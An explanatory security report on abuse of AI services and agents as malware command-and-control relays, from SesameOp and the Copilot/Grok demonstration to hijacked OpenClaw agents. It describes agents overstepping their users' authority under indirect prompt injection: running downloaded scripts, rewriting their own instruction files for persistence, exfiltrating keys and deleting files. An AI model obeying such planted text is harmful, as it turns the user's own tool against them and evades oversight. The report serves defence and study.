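# AI agents as command-and-control relays: how the abuse works, and how to detect and contain it

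## What command and control is, and what an agent's tools can do

Command and control (C2) is the channel through which an attacker sends commands to a compromised machine and receives results. Most long intrusions depend on one, because breaking into a computer is of limited use to an intruder who cannot then control it. Much of network defence therefore consists of finding and cutting these channels. Attackers have run C2 over their own web servers, over chat networks, email and cloud storage, and most recently over AI services and AI agents. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that can call tools and act on what they return. An agent that can open web pages and run commands on a computer already has most of the abilities that an attacker would otherwise have to write into malware.

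### The C2 cycle

A command-and-control channel connects an operator to an implant. The operator is the person or group issuing commands. The implant is whatever on the victim's machine receives those commands and has them carried out, usually a small malicious program. The American non-profit MITRE lists dozens of ways to connect the two in ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attack techniques, and notes that attackers commonly try to make their traffic look like the network's normal activity.

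The order of events is much the same whatever the carrier. A backdoor named GRIDTIDE makes a good example because its channel was an ordinary online spreadsheet. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026), a suspected Chinese espionage group with 53 confirmed victims in 42 countries used it, mainly against telecoms companies. One full turn of the cycle went like this:

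1. Foothold. The group got onto a server. Google could not establish how, though the group has a record of breaking in through web servers and devices at the edge of a network. It installed GRIDTIDE as a system service, so that the program would keep running.
2. Check-in. This is a regular contact in which the implant asks for new commands (security texts also say "beacon"). GRIDTIDE opened a Google Sheets document that the group controlled, wrote in a short description of the machine, and looked in one agreed cell.
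3. Command. The operator left a command in that cell.
4. Execution. GRIDTIDE passed the command to the machine's shell, the text interface through which administrators and programs run other programs.
5. Result. It wrote the output into other cells and replaced the command with a status note.
6. Next check-in. It looked in the cell again, every second at first. If no command came for a while, it slowed to random gaps of several minutes, probably to make less noise while the operator was away.

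The implant starts every exchange here. Firewalls usually block connections that begin outside the network and allow many that begin inside, so an implant can connect out much more easily than an operator can connect in. The network evidence is therefore mostly repeated outbound connections from a program with no obvious reason to make them. Execution also leaves traces. In the investigation that exposed GRIDTIDE, the first alert was about a program in a temporary directory that had started a shell with full administrator rights.

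### Attacks on the channel, and the move to trusted services

In the simplest arrangement, the implant calls a server that belongs to the operator. Anyone who learns the server's address can attack the channel. A company can block the address at its firewall. Police can seize the server or redirect the implants' traffic to a computer of their own ("sinkholing"). Either police action stops the operator's commands from arriving, which disarms the malware on thousands of machines before anyone has removed it.

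Police forces now do this on a large scale. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports that in one week of June 2026, authorities neutralised 326 servers and 142 domains behind three malware services, including the password stealer StealC. The effect may not last. Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) reports that StealC lost 102 servers in a further round that November, so either its operators had rebuilt or the June action had missed part of the network.

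Attackers also design their command channels to survive disruption. MITRE describes implants that switch to a fallback channel when the main one fails, and others that generate their own list of possible domain names, potentially thousands, so that defenders cannot rely on blocking a short list. Infected machines in the Sality botnet passed messages among themselves, which left no central server to seize. According to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026), Europol had supported work against Sality since 2017, and sinkholing made the botnet's command channel inoperable in August 2026.

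An easier way to survive blocking is to use a service that the victim already trusts instead of a private server. MITRE's *Web Service* (2020), an ATT&CK entry that MITRE still updates, lists more than fifty groups, campaigns and pieces of malware that exchanged commands and results this way, many of them long before AI agents were available. ComRAT took its commands through Gmail's web interface. Crutch collected commands from Dropbox and uploaded stolen files to it. OilCheck read draft messages in a shared Outlook account, so neither side had to send an email. That last arrangement is a dead drop, a third-party place where one side leaves a message and the other collects it, so the two never connect directly. Attackers have also used note-taking sites such as Notion, which Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) names alongside Gmail and Dropbox.

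These services appeal to attackers because staff computers contact them all day, the provider encrypts the connection, and a company that blocks the address also stops its own staff from working. But the attacker depends on an account that the provider can close, which Check Point Research regards as the usual drawback of such channels. Google responded to GRIDTIDE by shutting down the group's cloud projects and disabling the accounts behind the spreadsheet. A victim who found the same traffic could clean the infected server and report the account, but would have to wait for Google to close it. Google also expects the group to work hard at rebuilding.

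### The agent loop

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the loop that most agents follow. At each step the model reads its context, which is all the text it receives at that step, including instructions, files and tool results. It reasons about what to do next and then makes a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to do something, such as fetch a page or run a command. The software adds the result to the context, and the model reads the whole context again. The loop ends when the task is complete or another stopping condition is met.

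In a harmless case, a programmer asks the coding agent on her laptop to fix a failing test (a test is a short program that checks whether another program works correctly). The first context contains the agent's standing instructions, a list of its tools and her request. The model outputs a request for a shell command that runs the tests. The software runs the command and adds the output to the context, including an error from one failed test that mentions a library for handling dates. The model then outputs a request to fetch the library's release notes from the web, and the software downloads the page and adds its text to the context. The notes show that a function has a new name in the latest version, so the model outputs requests to edit the programmer's file and then run the tests again. After the tests pass, it writes her a two-line summary.

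The model produced only text and never accessed the disk or the network itself. Ordinary software acted on that text with whatever permissions the programmer had given it.

In the same session, web fetch brought text from an outside address onto the machine, and shell execution ran commands there. These match the receiving and executing steps of the C2 cycle, which an implant normally carries out, and the agent could do both before any attacker was involved. MITRE's *AI Agent*, the entry for this technique in ATLAS, a companion catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is based on the same observation: agents often have tools that run shell commands and reach the internet, which makes them "capable C2 agents". The agent can also return the result fairly easily. A shell command can upload a file, and even a plain fetch can send data out as part of the requested address.

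The web fetch tool and the shell overlap, so removing one of them may not solve the problem. A shell with free access to the internet can download a page by itself, so an agent that loses its web fetch tool but keeps such a shell can still receive commands.

An implant checks in for new commands without prompting, whereas the agent in the example stopped when the test passed. An attacker who wants a lasting channel has to make the agent check in repeatedly. One way is to use a persistent instruction file, which is a memory, configuration or schedule file that the agent rereads in later sessions and treats as instructions. MITRE lists changing an agent's configuration and poisoning its context as the means of keeping control.

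### Indirect prompt injection

The operator still needs a way to make the agent work for them. In the example, the release notes changed what the agent did, which was the purpose of reading them. If the page had also told any AI agent that opened it to run an unrelated command, and the model had complied, that would have been indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker needs no access to the laptop or the conversation, only the ability to write somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, an email or a shared document.

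Conventional software has a fairly firm defence against this. A program that downloads a page does not treat the text on it as commands unless somebody wrote code to do so, as the makers of GRIDTIDE did for the contents of a spreadsheet cell. A language model has no equivalent rule. Hofer and colleagues attribute this to how software prepares the context. It joins the standing instructions, the user's request and the tool results into one continuous sequence, with markers to show which is which, but nothing in the model's architecture keeps those parts separate. The model processes a planted instruction through the same mechanism as a genuine one, and whether it follows the instruction depends on what it learned in training about such text. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this failure "instruction boundary collapse" in their survey of agent security, *LLM agents security duality*, and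 place it first among the architectural weaknesses that lead to attacks on agents.

Better markers would not fully solve the problem, because much legitimate content consists of instructions. An agent that sets up a software project, for example, has to follow the steps in the project's documentation. Banning the agent from acting on anything it reads would stop the attack, but it would also stop most of the agent's useful work. The model therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and it can make mistakes.

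How often an agent follows planted instructions varies widely between models. Hofer and colleagues ran automated attacks on 80 pairs of tasks, each joining an ordinary user request to a malicious goal, in simulated office settings such as email and banking. In their more successful method, one model repeatedly rewrites the planted text based on the target's responses. This made a small open model, Qwen3-4B, carry out the attacker's action in 45.2% of cases. The rate against GPT-5 was about 5%, or 30% on a looser measure that allowed four independent attempts. The looser measure better reflects an operator who can plant text in many places or try repeatedly. Injections the researchers tuned on the small models did not transfer to GPT-5.

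These figures suggest that a capable model makes a successful injection less likely but still possible. They are limited because newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, and because the attacks aimed at single unauthorised actions, such as sending an email, which is much less than keeping an agent in a C2 cycle for days.

### Four forms of relay

AI services and agents can take four different places in the C2 cycle:

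- In a message-store relay, malware and operator leave messages for each other in an account at an AI service, with no model involved, as in the real intrusion that Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes.
- In a fetch relay, malware asks a hosted AI assistant to open the operator's web page and reads the command from the assistant's reply, which Check Point Research demonstrated with Microsoft Copilot and Grok.
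- A hijacked agent is the victim's own agent, steered by injected instructions into fetching and carrying out an operator's commands.
- An attacker-run agent is one that an intruder installs or starts on a machine already compromised.

Three questions do most of the sorting: where does the agent run, does a model interpret the command, and who executes it?

| Form | Where does the agent run? | Does a model interpret the command? | Who executes it? |
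|---|---|---|---|
| Message-store relay | Nowhere; the AI service only stores messages | No | The malware |
| Fetch relay | On the AI provider's servers | A model reads the page and passes the command on, but does not act on it | The malware |
| Hijacked agent | Where the victim set it up, often the victim's own machine | Yes | The agent, through its tools |
| Attacker-run agent | On the compromised machine | Yes | The agent, through its tools |

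A hijacked agent and an attacker-run agent can look identical, so it helps to ask whose agent it is. An attacker who hijacks the victim's agent relies on prompt injection, and the model may refuse the injected instructions because they don't come from its user. An attacker who starts their own agent is its user and can instruct it directly, but must first have broken into the machine some other way.

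Some malware calls a model without fitting any of the four. MITRE describes a program named LAMEHUG that asked a hosted model to write Windows commands for collecting system information and documents, ran them, and sent what it collected to servers the attackers controlled. The model wrote the commands itself rather than relaying them from an operator, and the stolen files left through a conventional channel that a defender could look for with the usual methods.

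## Relays that run through a hosted AI service

Two of the four forms of relay, message-store and fetch, pass through a service hosted by an AI company. The victim does not need to use AI at all, because the malware contacts the service itself. The public evidence comes mainly from one case of each. In a real intrusion, Microsoft found SesameOp, a backdoor that uses a message-store relay. Check Point Research demonstrated a fetch relay through the public web pages of Microsoft Copilot and xAI's Grok.

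### SesameOp

In July 2025 Microsoft's incident responders were investigating a break-in at an organisation where the intruders had kept access for several months. In its analysis, published that November, Microsoft did not name the victim or the group, but concluded that the intruders wanted long-term access for espionage.

The intruders passed commands around inside the network using web shells, which are small programs on a web server that run commands for whoever contacts them. The web shells got their commands from malicious processes that the intruders had hidden inside Visual Studio utilities, Microsoft's tools for programmers, by making those utilities load a malicious library. The investigators searched for more Visual Studio utilities that loaded unusual libraries and found further files, including SesameOp, that could connect the web shells to systems outside the network. They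 found SesameOp because programs on the machines behaved oddly, and learned that it communicated through OpenAI only when they analysed the file.

The service it used was OpenAI's Assistants API. An API is an interface that lets one company's software use another company's service, and the software usually identifies itself with a key, a secret string tied to an account. Developers used the Assistants API to build custom assistants on top of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's servers stored each assistant's name, description and instructions, along with the messages in its conversations. SesameOp and its operator used these records as labelled boxes in which to leave things for each other. One turn of the cycle went like this:

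1. Look up the account. SesameOp carried a key to an OpenAI account. It connected with the key and checked whether the account already held a record for the infected machine. On first contact it created one, which would also have shown the operator that a new machine was available.
2. Read the status. It downloaded the account's list of assistants and read a status field. The field could mean that the malware should wait, that a command was ready, or that a result was ready for the operator. The operator could also set the length of the wait.
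3. Collect the command. If a command was ready, SesameOp downloaded the encrypted message that contained it. It then deleted the message and the assistant entry that pointed to it, which left less for anyone who examined the account later.
4. Run it. The malware decrypted the command and ran it on the victim's machine.
5. Post the result. It encrypted the output, posted it as a new message, and created an assistant entry whose status told the operator to collect it.

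Microsoft found that the backdoor used neither OpenAI's software for building agents nor any function that runs a model, although its internal name contains the words "OpenAI Agent". OpenAI reviewed the account and also found that it had not used any models and had made only a limited number of API calls. Safety training that teaches a model to refuse malicious requests was irrelevant because no model received one. A filter that scanned the stored messages would have found only encrypted text.

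Microsoft calls the technique a misuse of built-in capabilities rather than a vulnerability or misconfiguration. The service worked as OpenAI had designed it, storing messages and returning them to whoever held the key, so OpenAI had no flaw to patch and could act only against the particular customer. After a joint investigation with Microsoft, OpenAI disabled the key and the account that the intruders were believed to have used.

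Microsoft dates the intrusion to several months before July 2025 but does not say how long SesameOp had been running. The intruders made few API calls, perhaps to avoid notice, or perhaps because they kept SesameOp mostly in reserve and relied on some other way in.

### The Copilot and Grok demonstration

SesameOp's channel ended because it depended on an account, and Check Point Research set out to remove that weakness. In February 2026, the team described an attack that requires an AI service to accept requests without a login or API key. The service's assistant must also open any web page the attacker chooses, in a way that carries data in both directions. Data can go out in the requested web address and come back in the assistant's report of the page's contents. Copilot and Grok both met these conditions at the time.

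For the operator's server, the researchers registered a domain and put up a fan site for Siamese cats, which they had an AI tool write. In place of malware they wrote a small Windows program. The exchange then ran as follows:

1. The program collected some basic information about the machine it was on.
2. It added that information to the address of a page on the cat site.
3. It opened the AI service's public web page in a hidden window, using WebView2, a component with which Windows programs display web content.
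4. It prompted the assistant to open the address and summarise the page. The assistant's fetch ran on the provider's servers, so the cat site received the information from the provider and had no contact with the infected machine.
5. The page contained a command, which the assistant repeated in its answer.
6. The program picked the command out of the answer and ran it.

The command opened the Windows calculator on a test machine. Security researchers often open the calculator because it is a harmless way to prove that they can run a program of their choice. The services checked content, and some tried to block or clean up requests that too obviously carried malicious or sensitive data, but those checks did not stop the demonstration.

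In a fetch relay, the malware is the assistant's user. It requests the page and the command on it, so the page doesn't have to trick the assistant into disobeying anyone, as it would when hijacking an agent through indirect prompt injection. The assistant runs nothing on the victim's machine. The abuse is hard to prevent by training the model, because opening a page about cats and reporting what it contains is ordinary work for an assistant, and what the malware does with the reply isn't visible to the model or the provider.

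### How far the evidence goes

SesameOp shows that a capable group used an AI service for command and control against a real victim. It is weaker evidence that AI services offer attackers anything special. The intruders used the OpenAI account as GRIDTIDE used a spreadsheet, probably for the same reasons. Another online service that stored messages for its customers could have served the same purpose.

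The Copilot and Grok demonstration depends much more on what AI assistants can do, but nobody was attacked. Check Point Research's scenario starts with a machine that an attacker has already infected, and the technique gives the attacker another way to communicate with it. The technique does not get an attacker into a company, and it does not break into Copilot, Grok or anybody's account with them.

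The demonstration also ran under easy conditions, with the program receiving one command on a machine that the researchers controlled. They argue that it would not be difficult to extend the program into a full implant that registers with its operator, sleeps, checks in again and downloads more malware, which is plausible because the channel already carried data both ways. But a lasting channel has to work hundreds of times, and the demonstration did not measure how often the assistant returned the command intact. Unlike a message store, which returns the exact text left in it, an assistant may reword the command, leave it out of the summary or refuse the request, and the provider can change the model's behaviour without warning.

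An attacker would accept that unreliability only to gain anonymity, which matters most to someone who expects to lose accounts. An attacker with a supply of fresh accounts at Dropbox or OpenAI may see little point in it.

Check Point, the research team's parent company, also has a commercial interest here, since a shorter post it published about the same work recommends its own product for inspecting traffic to AI services. Microsoft confirmed the technical finding. It is less certain that such traffic would blend into a company's normal use of AI, because that depends on what the company monitors. A firewall that records only destinations would log a visit to Copilot. Software on the computer could also log that the visit came from an unfamiliar program with a hidden window.

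Some malware only imitates AI traffic, which makes it easier for defenders to deal with. Akamai's *What We Do in the Shadow (AI)* describes a sample that tried to connect directly to an IP address and, when that failed, contacted a server whose web address ended like that of a standard AI chat interface. Its requests lacked fields that a real chat request must have, such as a model name. No AI company was involved, so a company could block the server without cutting off any service its staff used.

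### Who can cut the channel

The two designs leave different parties with the power to stop them.

| Who | Message-store relay (SesameOp) | Fetch relay (Copilot and Grok) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI provider | Can disable the key and account, which cuts off every machine that uses them | Has no key or account to disable; can require a login, limit what the assistant fetches, or block the operator's site |
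| The victim | Can block the service's API address or remove the malware; cannot revoke the operator's key, but can report it | Can block the assistant's web page or remove the malware; can report the operator's site |
| Web host, domain registrar or police | Have no operator's server in the channel to seize | Can take down the operator's site once somebody has identified it |

OpenAI could shut down SesameOp's channel by closing the account it used. The malware contained the account's key, so anyone who recovered the program from an infected machine could tell OpenAI which account to close. Once a key is disabled, the operator can't use the same channel to send the malware a new one and needs another way into the network. The intruders in this case may still have had access through the web shells they had left inside, so the network had to be cleaned even after the account was closed.

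Revoking a key is harder when it belongs to an innocent customer. Mascellino (2026), in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries*, reports on malware that can fall back on its victims' OpenAI keys. Unlike SesameOp, NIK uses the keys to query a model, but a message-store relay running on a stolen key would pose the same problem. The provider would see a genuine customer's account, perhaps with years of normal use. Disabling the key would also break any legitimate software the customer had built on it. The customer would have to issue new keys, update its programs, and make sure the malware could not steal the replacements.

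Anonymous access removes this control altogether. Check Point Research makes this its main argument: with no key to revoke and possibly no account to block, the usual ways of shutting down an abused service lose much of their effect. MITRE reasons the same way in its ATLAS catalogue, which now has an entry for the technique. MITRE's *AI Service Web Interface* notes that attackers who use an assistant without logging in may avoid every control that depends on keys, accounts or user identities. (A separate entry, AML.T0096, deals with channels that run through an AI service's API.)

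The argument is right about credentials, but it omits that a fetch relay, unlike SesameOp, depends on a website the operator controls. The registrar or hosting company can shut that site down, and the police can seize or sinkhole it. The AI provider can also refuse to fetch from it, which would cut off every infected machine that reaches the site through that assistant. Finding the site is harder, because the victim's firewall logs show connections to Copilot or Grok, not to the site itself. Its address appears in the malware, in the prompt the malware sends, and in any records the provider keeps of the pages its assistant opens. A defender therefore needs either the malware or the provider's help, and an operator who expects to lose the site can prepare others.

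Requiring a login would again give the provider an account to close. Check Point Research recommends this, along with tighter limits on web fetching and better tools for companies to see which outside addresses an assistant opens on their behalf. A login requirement would inconvenience people who like to ask a quick question without signing up, and how much it helps depends on how hard it is to open an account. If an attacker can register accounts in bulk or take over a real user's session, a login won't end the channel, but it will slow it down and create records for investigators.

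### What the providers changed afterwards

Check Point Research told both companies about its findings. According to Check Point, Microsoft confirmed them and, to address the behaviour, changed how Copilot fetches web pages. It is unclear what the change was. *Researchers Turn Copilot and Grok Into Secret Malware Command Channels* (2026), an article on the small news site Intelligibberish and a weak source, reports that Microsoft gave no details. Microsoft may have limited which addresses Copilot opens, removed data from those addresses, or restricted anonymous users, and each would leave a different gap. Without a public retest, an organisation cannot assume this route is closed.

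In Techzine's *AI platforms open new route for malware campaigns*, a Microsoft spokesperson said that attackers on a compromised machine will always try to use whatever services are available, including AI services. The company recommended several layers of defence, some to prevent infection and others to limit the damage. Both points are fair, because a fetch relay needs an infected machine, and an intruder who loses Copilot can turn to something else. But they understate the provider's role, because the victim can't see the assistant's fetches or change its rules for anonymous users, and the provider can.

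Check Point's account of the response mentions a fix at Microsoft but none at xAI. Intelligibberish reported on 20 February 2026 that xAI had made no public comment about changing Grok. The company may have changed it quietly since then, but defenders should treat Grok as still usable as a relay until there is evidence of a change.

OpenAI shut down the Assistants API, the service behind SesameOp, on 26 August 2026, according to its *Assistants migration guide*. It had announced the shutdown in August 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). In *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that requests for a particular assistant and for the whole list of assistants both return an error. SesameOp needed that list to find its commands, so any copy still running can no longer complete its cycle, whatever key it uses.

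The closure was a product decision with no stated connection to SesameOp. OpenAI announced it more than two months before Microsoft published the case, explaining that a newer interface, the Responses API, could now do everything the old one did. The Responses API also works with stored conversations, which, according to the migration guide, can hold messages, tool calls and their results on OpenAI's servers. The shutdown therefore broke SesameOp as written, but one program can still leave text in an account for another to collect, which is the general feature that made the malware possible.

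Developers in the forum thread complained that OpenAI had deleted the contents of their assistants, and one recovered his from logs that his own company had kept. An organisation that learns only now that it had SesameOp in 2025 may also find that the provider's data is gone, so it should check its own network and computer logs first. The same developer said he had known about the shutdown but learned that his company used the interface only when users complained. A company that does not know which of its programs contact OpenAI is unlikely to notice a malicious one. Microsoft's report includes a search query that lists programs that contact OpenAI.

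### Fetch relays in real intrusions

Check Point wrote in February 2026 that it had not seen attackers use the technique in active campaigns. Gontarek (2026) repeated this in the Polish press later that month, in *Asystenci AI jako ukryte kanały dla malware*. There appears to have been no public report of a real case between then and the end of October. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has an entry for the technique, but it also includes techniques that only researchers have demonstrated, so the entry is not evidence of real attacks.

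The lack of cases is some evidence that attackers have not widely adopted the method. A fetch relay needs a malicious program on the victim's machine, so investigators could find it as they found SesameOp, by noticing something wrong on the machine and tracing it to the channel. But eight months is a short time. The SesameOp intruders had been inside for several months when Microsoft's investigators arrived, and almost four more passed before the public heard of it. An intrusion that began in the spring of 2026 with a fetch relay could easily still be unknown or unpublished.

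Several newer pieces of malware contact AI services but are not fetch relays because, like LAMEHUG, they use a model to choose what to do rather than to relay an operator's command. *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) describes a botnet that has Grok choose from a list of predefined actions. *When command and control moves into model APIs* (Neely, 2026) describes a Windows implant that asks several commercial models what to do next and follows the majority. This implant may not have reached any victims. The security firm Cisco Talos analysed its code and development builds but has not confirmed that anyone has deployed it.

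## Agents on the victim's machine that take an attacker's commands

SesameOp and the Copilot and Grok demonstration both needed a malicious program on the victim's machine, because the AI service carried the commands but didn't run them. An agent on that machine can do both. An attacker can hijack the agent the victim already uses, or break in some other way and then start one. Researchers have demonstrated hijacking several times since 2024, but most of the real cases companies have reported involve intruders who had already broken in.

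### The 2024 test, which ended in ordinary malware

In 2024, days after Anthropic released a test version of Claude Computer Use, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tried to turn it against its user. The tool lets a model operate a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking, typing and running shell commands. *ZombAIs*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how he set up a server with Sliver, a command-and-control kit that security testers use, and built a standard Sliver implant. He then wrote a web page with instructions for the agent and had Claude open it.

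The injection in the page got Claude to run a shell command on the first try. Getting Claude to install the implant was harder. In the first attempts, Claude flagged the web address as untrusted and the action as potentially dangerous, but a later version of the page got it to download the file. When Claude didn't find the file in the download folder, it searched the machine for it, gave it permission to run and started it. The implant connected to Rehberger's server, which gave him a shell on the machine.

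Claude had no further part in the channel. Rehberger's commands now went to the Sliver implant, which would have kept working if the user had closed Claude. A defender could have looked for this implant like any other. Claude had acted like an employee who opens a malicious attachment, but it was more useful to the attacker than a simple script, which would probably have stopped when the file was missing.

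The test is too old to be much evidence of how current Claude models respond to such a page. Anthropic had warned of this risk in the product's documentation. The test is still of interest because the attacker no longer needed the agent once it had delivered the malware. Later researchers asked whether an attacker needed the malware at all.

### How the agent itself becomes the implant

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that Peter Steinberger released in late 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can browse the web and run commands. A coding agent usually stops when it finishes its task, but OpenClaw keeps running. Every 30 minutes by default, it prompts its model to carry out any tasks listed in a text file, the heartbeat file. A user might list a task such as checking the inbox for urgent messages. An attacker who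 can write to the file can make OpenClaw check in regularly for commands, without having to build a separate mechanism for it.

In February 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used the heartbeat file in this way. McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, describe a complete cycle:

1. The agent reads planted content. A user asked OpenClaw to summarise a web page, and the page contained instructions from the researchers.
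2. A tool call follows. The model requested a shell command that downloaded and ran a script. OpenClaw ran it without asking the user for approval, and without a sandbox, which is a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach.
3. The instruction becomes persistent. The script added lines to the heartbeat file. OpenClaw puts this file's text into the standing instructions for every new chat, so the lines outlasted the conversation about the web page.
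4. The agent checks in. At each heartbeat, the model read the added lines and visited the researchers' server to look for tasks.
5. It receives a task. The server held the task as text for the model to read.
6. It carries out the task with its own tools. In the demonstration, the agent ran a script that collected the API keys and access tokens that OpenClaw had stored on the machine.
7. It reports. The same script sent the keys to the researchers' server.

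The first three steps happen once, and the other four repeat. After the third step, the agent no longer needs the web page, so taking the page down or starting a new chat would not end the channel.

The researchers could have done all their damage at the second step, since they could already run any command on the machine. The remaining steps gave them continuing control without a separate implant. They left only a few lines of text on the machine, in a file meant for such text, and a program the user had chosen to install contacted their server.

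McCauley and colleagues attribute the third step to OpenClaw's design, which builds the model's standing instructions partly from files in the agent's own workspace that the agent can edit. This conflicts with a long-standing rule in conventional security that a running program should not be able to change the instructions it is executing. Editable instructions are convenient when a user asks the assistant to remember something, but they also allow text from a web page to become one of the agent's own instructions if the model makes a single error.

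MITRE added the demonstration to ATLAS as a case study. MITRE (2026) summarises it as showing that a single injection can turn a language model into "a persistent, automated command & control implant". The same review separates techniques that researchers have demonstrated from those that attackers have used. It classed poisoning an agent's memory as demonstrated, and malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, some of which installed a password stealer, as already used by attackers.

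HiddenLayer ran the attack on its own agent and did not report a success rate. OpenClaw was changing almost daily in early 2026, so the defaults that made the attack easy may have changed since. The cycle needs only an agent that reads outside content, can run commands or fetch pages, and rereads a file it can edit.

### A chat account as the channel

Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes a similar result, reached by a different method. In its hypothetical scenario, an employee had installed OpenClaw at work, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as its model, and connected it to the company's Slack and Google Workspace. The researchers planted instructions in a document that the agent read during an ordinary task. The agent then added a new chat connection to its own configuration, linking it to a Telegram bot that the researchers controlled.

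From then on, the researchers could message the agent just as its owner did. They asked for a list of the files on the desktop, then told the agent to find certain files, send their contents to an outside address and delete the originals. An operator with a chat connection does not have to wait for the next half-hourly heartbeat. The attack did not use the company's Slack and Google accounts after they delivered the document, so an administrator who watched only those services would have missed the later exchanges.

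The researchers then used the Telegram connection to set up a second channel to the agent. They had the agent create a Windows scheduled task that ran every two minutes and rewrote the file describing the agent's identity and behaviour. The added text told the agent to collect further instructions from an outside address. Removing the Telegram connection would have left this second channel open. If a defender had cleaned the identity file but missed the scheduled task, the task would have restored the text within two minutes.

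In the last step, the agent downloaded and ran a Sliver implant, so this attack ended much as Rehberger's had in 2024. Zenity Labs explains that with an implant, the attacker is no longer limited to what the agent can do. Zenity Labs could already read and delete files without the implant, but wanted it for the usual next steps in an intrusion, such as moving to other machines, stealing more passwords or installing ransomware.

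Zenity Labs also claims that replacing the model would not materially change the outcome. Its demonstration supports only the narrower point that a strong model did not prevent this attack. The broader claim is hard to reconcile with Hofer and colleagues' results, in which a small open model carried out injected actions far more often than GPT-5 did. It also conflicts with Rehberger's later findings.

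### Agent Commander

In March 2026, Rehberger presented a server that could control several hijacked agents at once. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* describes how he used indirect prompt injection to enrol OpenClaw and two similar assistants, Kimi Claw and NanoClaw. OpenClaw received the instructions in an email, which it processed without being asked. Kimi Claw read them in a document its user had asked it to analyse, and NanoClaw read them on a website it visited.

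Rehberger used OpenClaw's heartbeat file to leave a persistent instruction. NanoClaw has no heartbeat, so his injection made the agent create a recurring scheduled task instead. He also used a scheduled task for Kimi Claw. An agent without a heartbeat file is therefore not safe from this attack if it can schedule its own work.

All three agents then appeared on a dashboard, where Rehberger could type tasks for them in ordinary English. For example, he asked OpenClaw to open the user's Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it, and the agent worked out how to do each part. He also lists tasks an attacker could set, such as examining a machine and writing an executive summary of what is on it.

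The operator of a hijacked agent can describe a result and let the model choose the commands, whereas the operator of a conventional implant has to know which command will produce that result on each machine. Embrace The Red expects this to lower the skill an attacker needs. It should also make it easier to send one message to many different machines, since each agent can adapt the task to its system. But the operator gives up control over how the agent does the task, or whether it does it at all.

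Rehberger repeatedly ran into agents that followed the planted instructions only in part. One followed them for a while and then ignored them entirely.

Another agent, running OpenClaw, identified the planted instruction as a backdoor some time after the compromise, while it was summarising the day's notes for its memory file. Rehberger does not explain why it noticed then. A model may be more likely to notice a strange instruction when reviewing what has happened than when carrying the instruction out, but a single case is weak evidence for this.

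The choice of model also affected how easily the attack worked. Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, caught more attempts than weaker models did, but after some testing Rehberger could find injections that worked reliably against it. NanoClaw's default setup did not specify a model, so the underlying software fell back on a very old one, which Rehberger thought was Claude Sonnet 3.5. He found that model very easy to attack.

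An owner may not know which model is exposed. OpenClaw's documentation mentions using a cheaper model for heartbeats to save money, and Embrace The Red reports that owners often do. Someone who chats with a strong model might therefore have a weaker one reading the heartbeat file every half hour, and that weaker model would have to detect any changes an attacker made to the file.

These observations come from one researcher's own tests. He does not say how many agents he tried or how often each failure occurred, so defenders cannot use his results to estimate whether a typical hijacked agent would obey for hours or for months.

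### What the unreliability means for each side

GRIDTIDE ran whatever its operator put in a spreadsheet cell, but a hijacked agent may decline a task or return something incomplete that looks finished. If the agent returns nothing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the model has declined the task, the computer is off, or someone has cleaned the instruction file.

An agent's errors are a bigger problem for an attacker who needs a long series of steps to work in the right order than for one who wants a single document and can ask again at the next check-in. If an agent performed each step correctly nine times in ten, and each step were independent of the others, it would complete a series of twenty steps without an error only about 12% of the time. An agent may notice and correct some of its errors, so the real figure could be higher, but the attacker still can't count on the series succeeding.

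An attacker can avoid the agent's unreliability by using it only once, to install an ordinary implant, as both Rehberger's 2024 test and Zenity Labs' demonstration did. This helps defenders in one respect, because security companies have long experience finding programs like Sliver and much less experience finding a malicious instruction in a text file. An attacker who keeps using the agent as the implant accepts lower reliability to avoid leaving an ordinary implant on the machine.

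Defenders cannot rely on the model's refusals either. A heartbeat every 30 minutes gives an operator 48 chances a day, so an agent that obeyed only one time in ten would still contact the operator about five times a day. In practice the attempts may not be independent, since the agent that stopped obeying Rehberger seems to have gone on ignoring him. But the planted text was presumably still in the file, and a change of model or a new version of the software might have led the agent to follow it again. The planted text therefore needs to be removed even if the agent has stopped following it.

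Testing has the same weakness. If a company sends a known injection to its agent and the agent ignores it, the test shows only how that model responded that time. Likewise, if an investigator replays a suspected attack and the agent does not react, the original attack may still have worked.

These agents also expose the victim to a risk that is unusual for command and control. Embrace The Red expects attackers to lose exact control over what their agents do, and regards that as dangerous in itself. An attacker who asks for "all the financial records" leaves the method to a model with the user's permissions. The model might move, overwrite or publish files that the attacker only wanted to copy.

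### Agents that an intruder starts

An attacker-run agent needs no planted content, although its model may still refuse a request that looks harmful. Hand (2026), in *cua-kit*, argues that an agent saves time even for an intruder who can already run commands on the machine. An intruder on an unfamiliar computer has to find out where passwords are stored, how the company releases its software and which internal systems the computer can reach. This search has traditionally slowed intrusions down. A coding agent is good at this search, and its owner may already have connected it to email, company documents and other internal services.

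Hand has built and publicly released three tools to demonstrate the risk. The first lists the agents on a machine and what they can reach. The second sends requests through an agent that the victim has installed, such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI or Cursor. The agent keeps the conversation's history, so an intruder can ask about a project, then ask how the company deploys it, and then ask for the credentials. In one example, the tool retrieved a Slack access token from the Safari browser.

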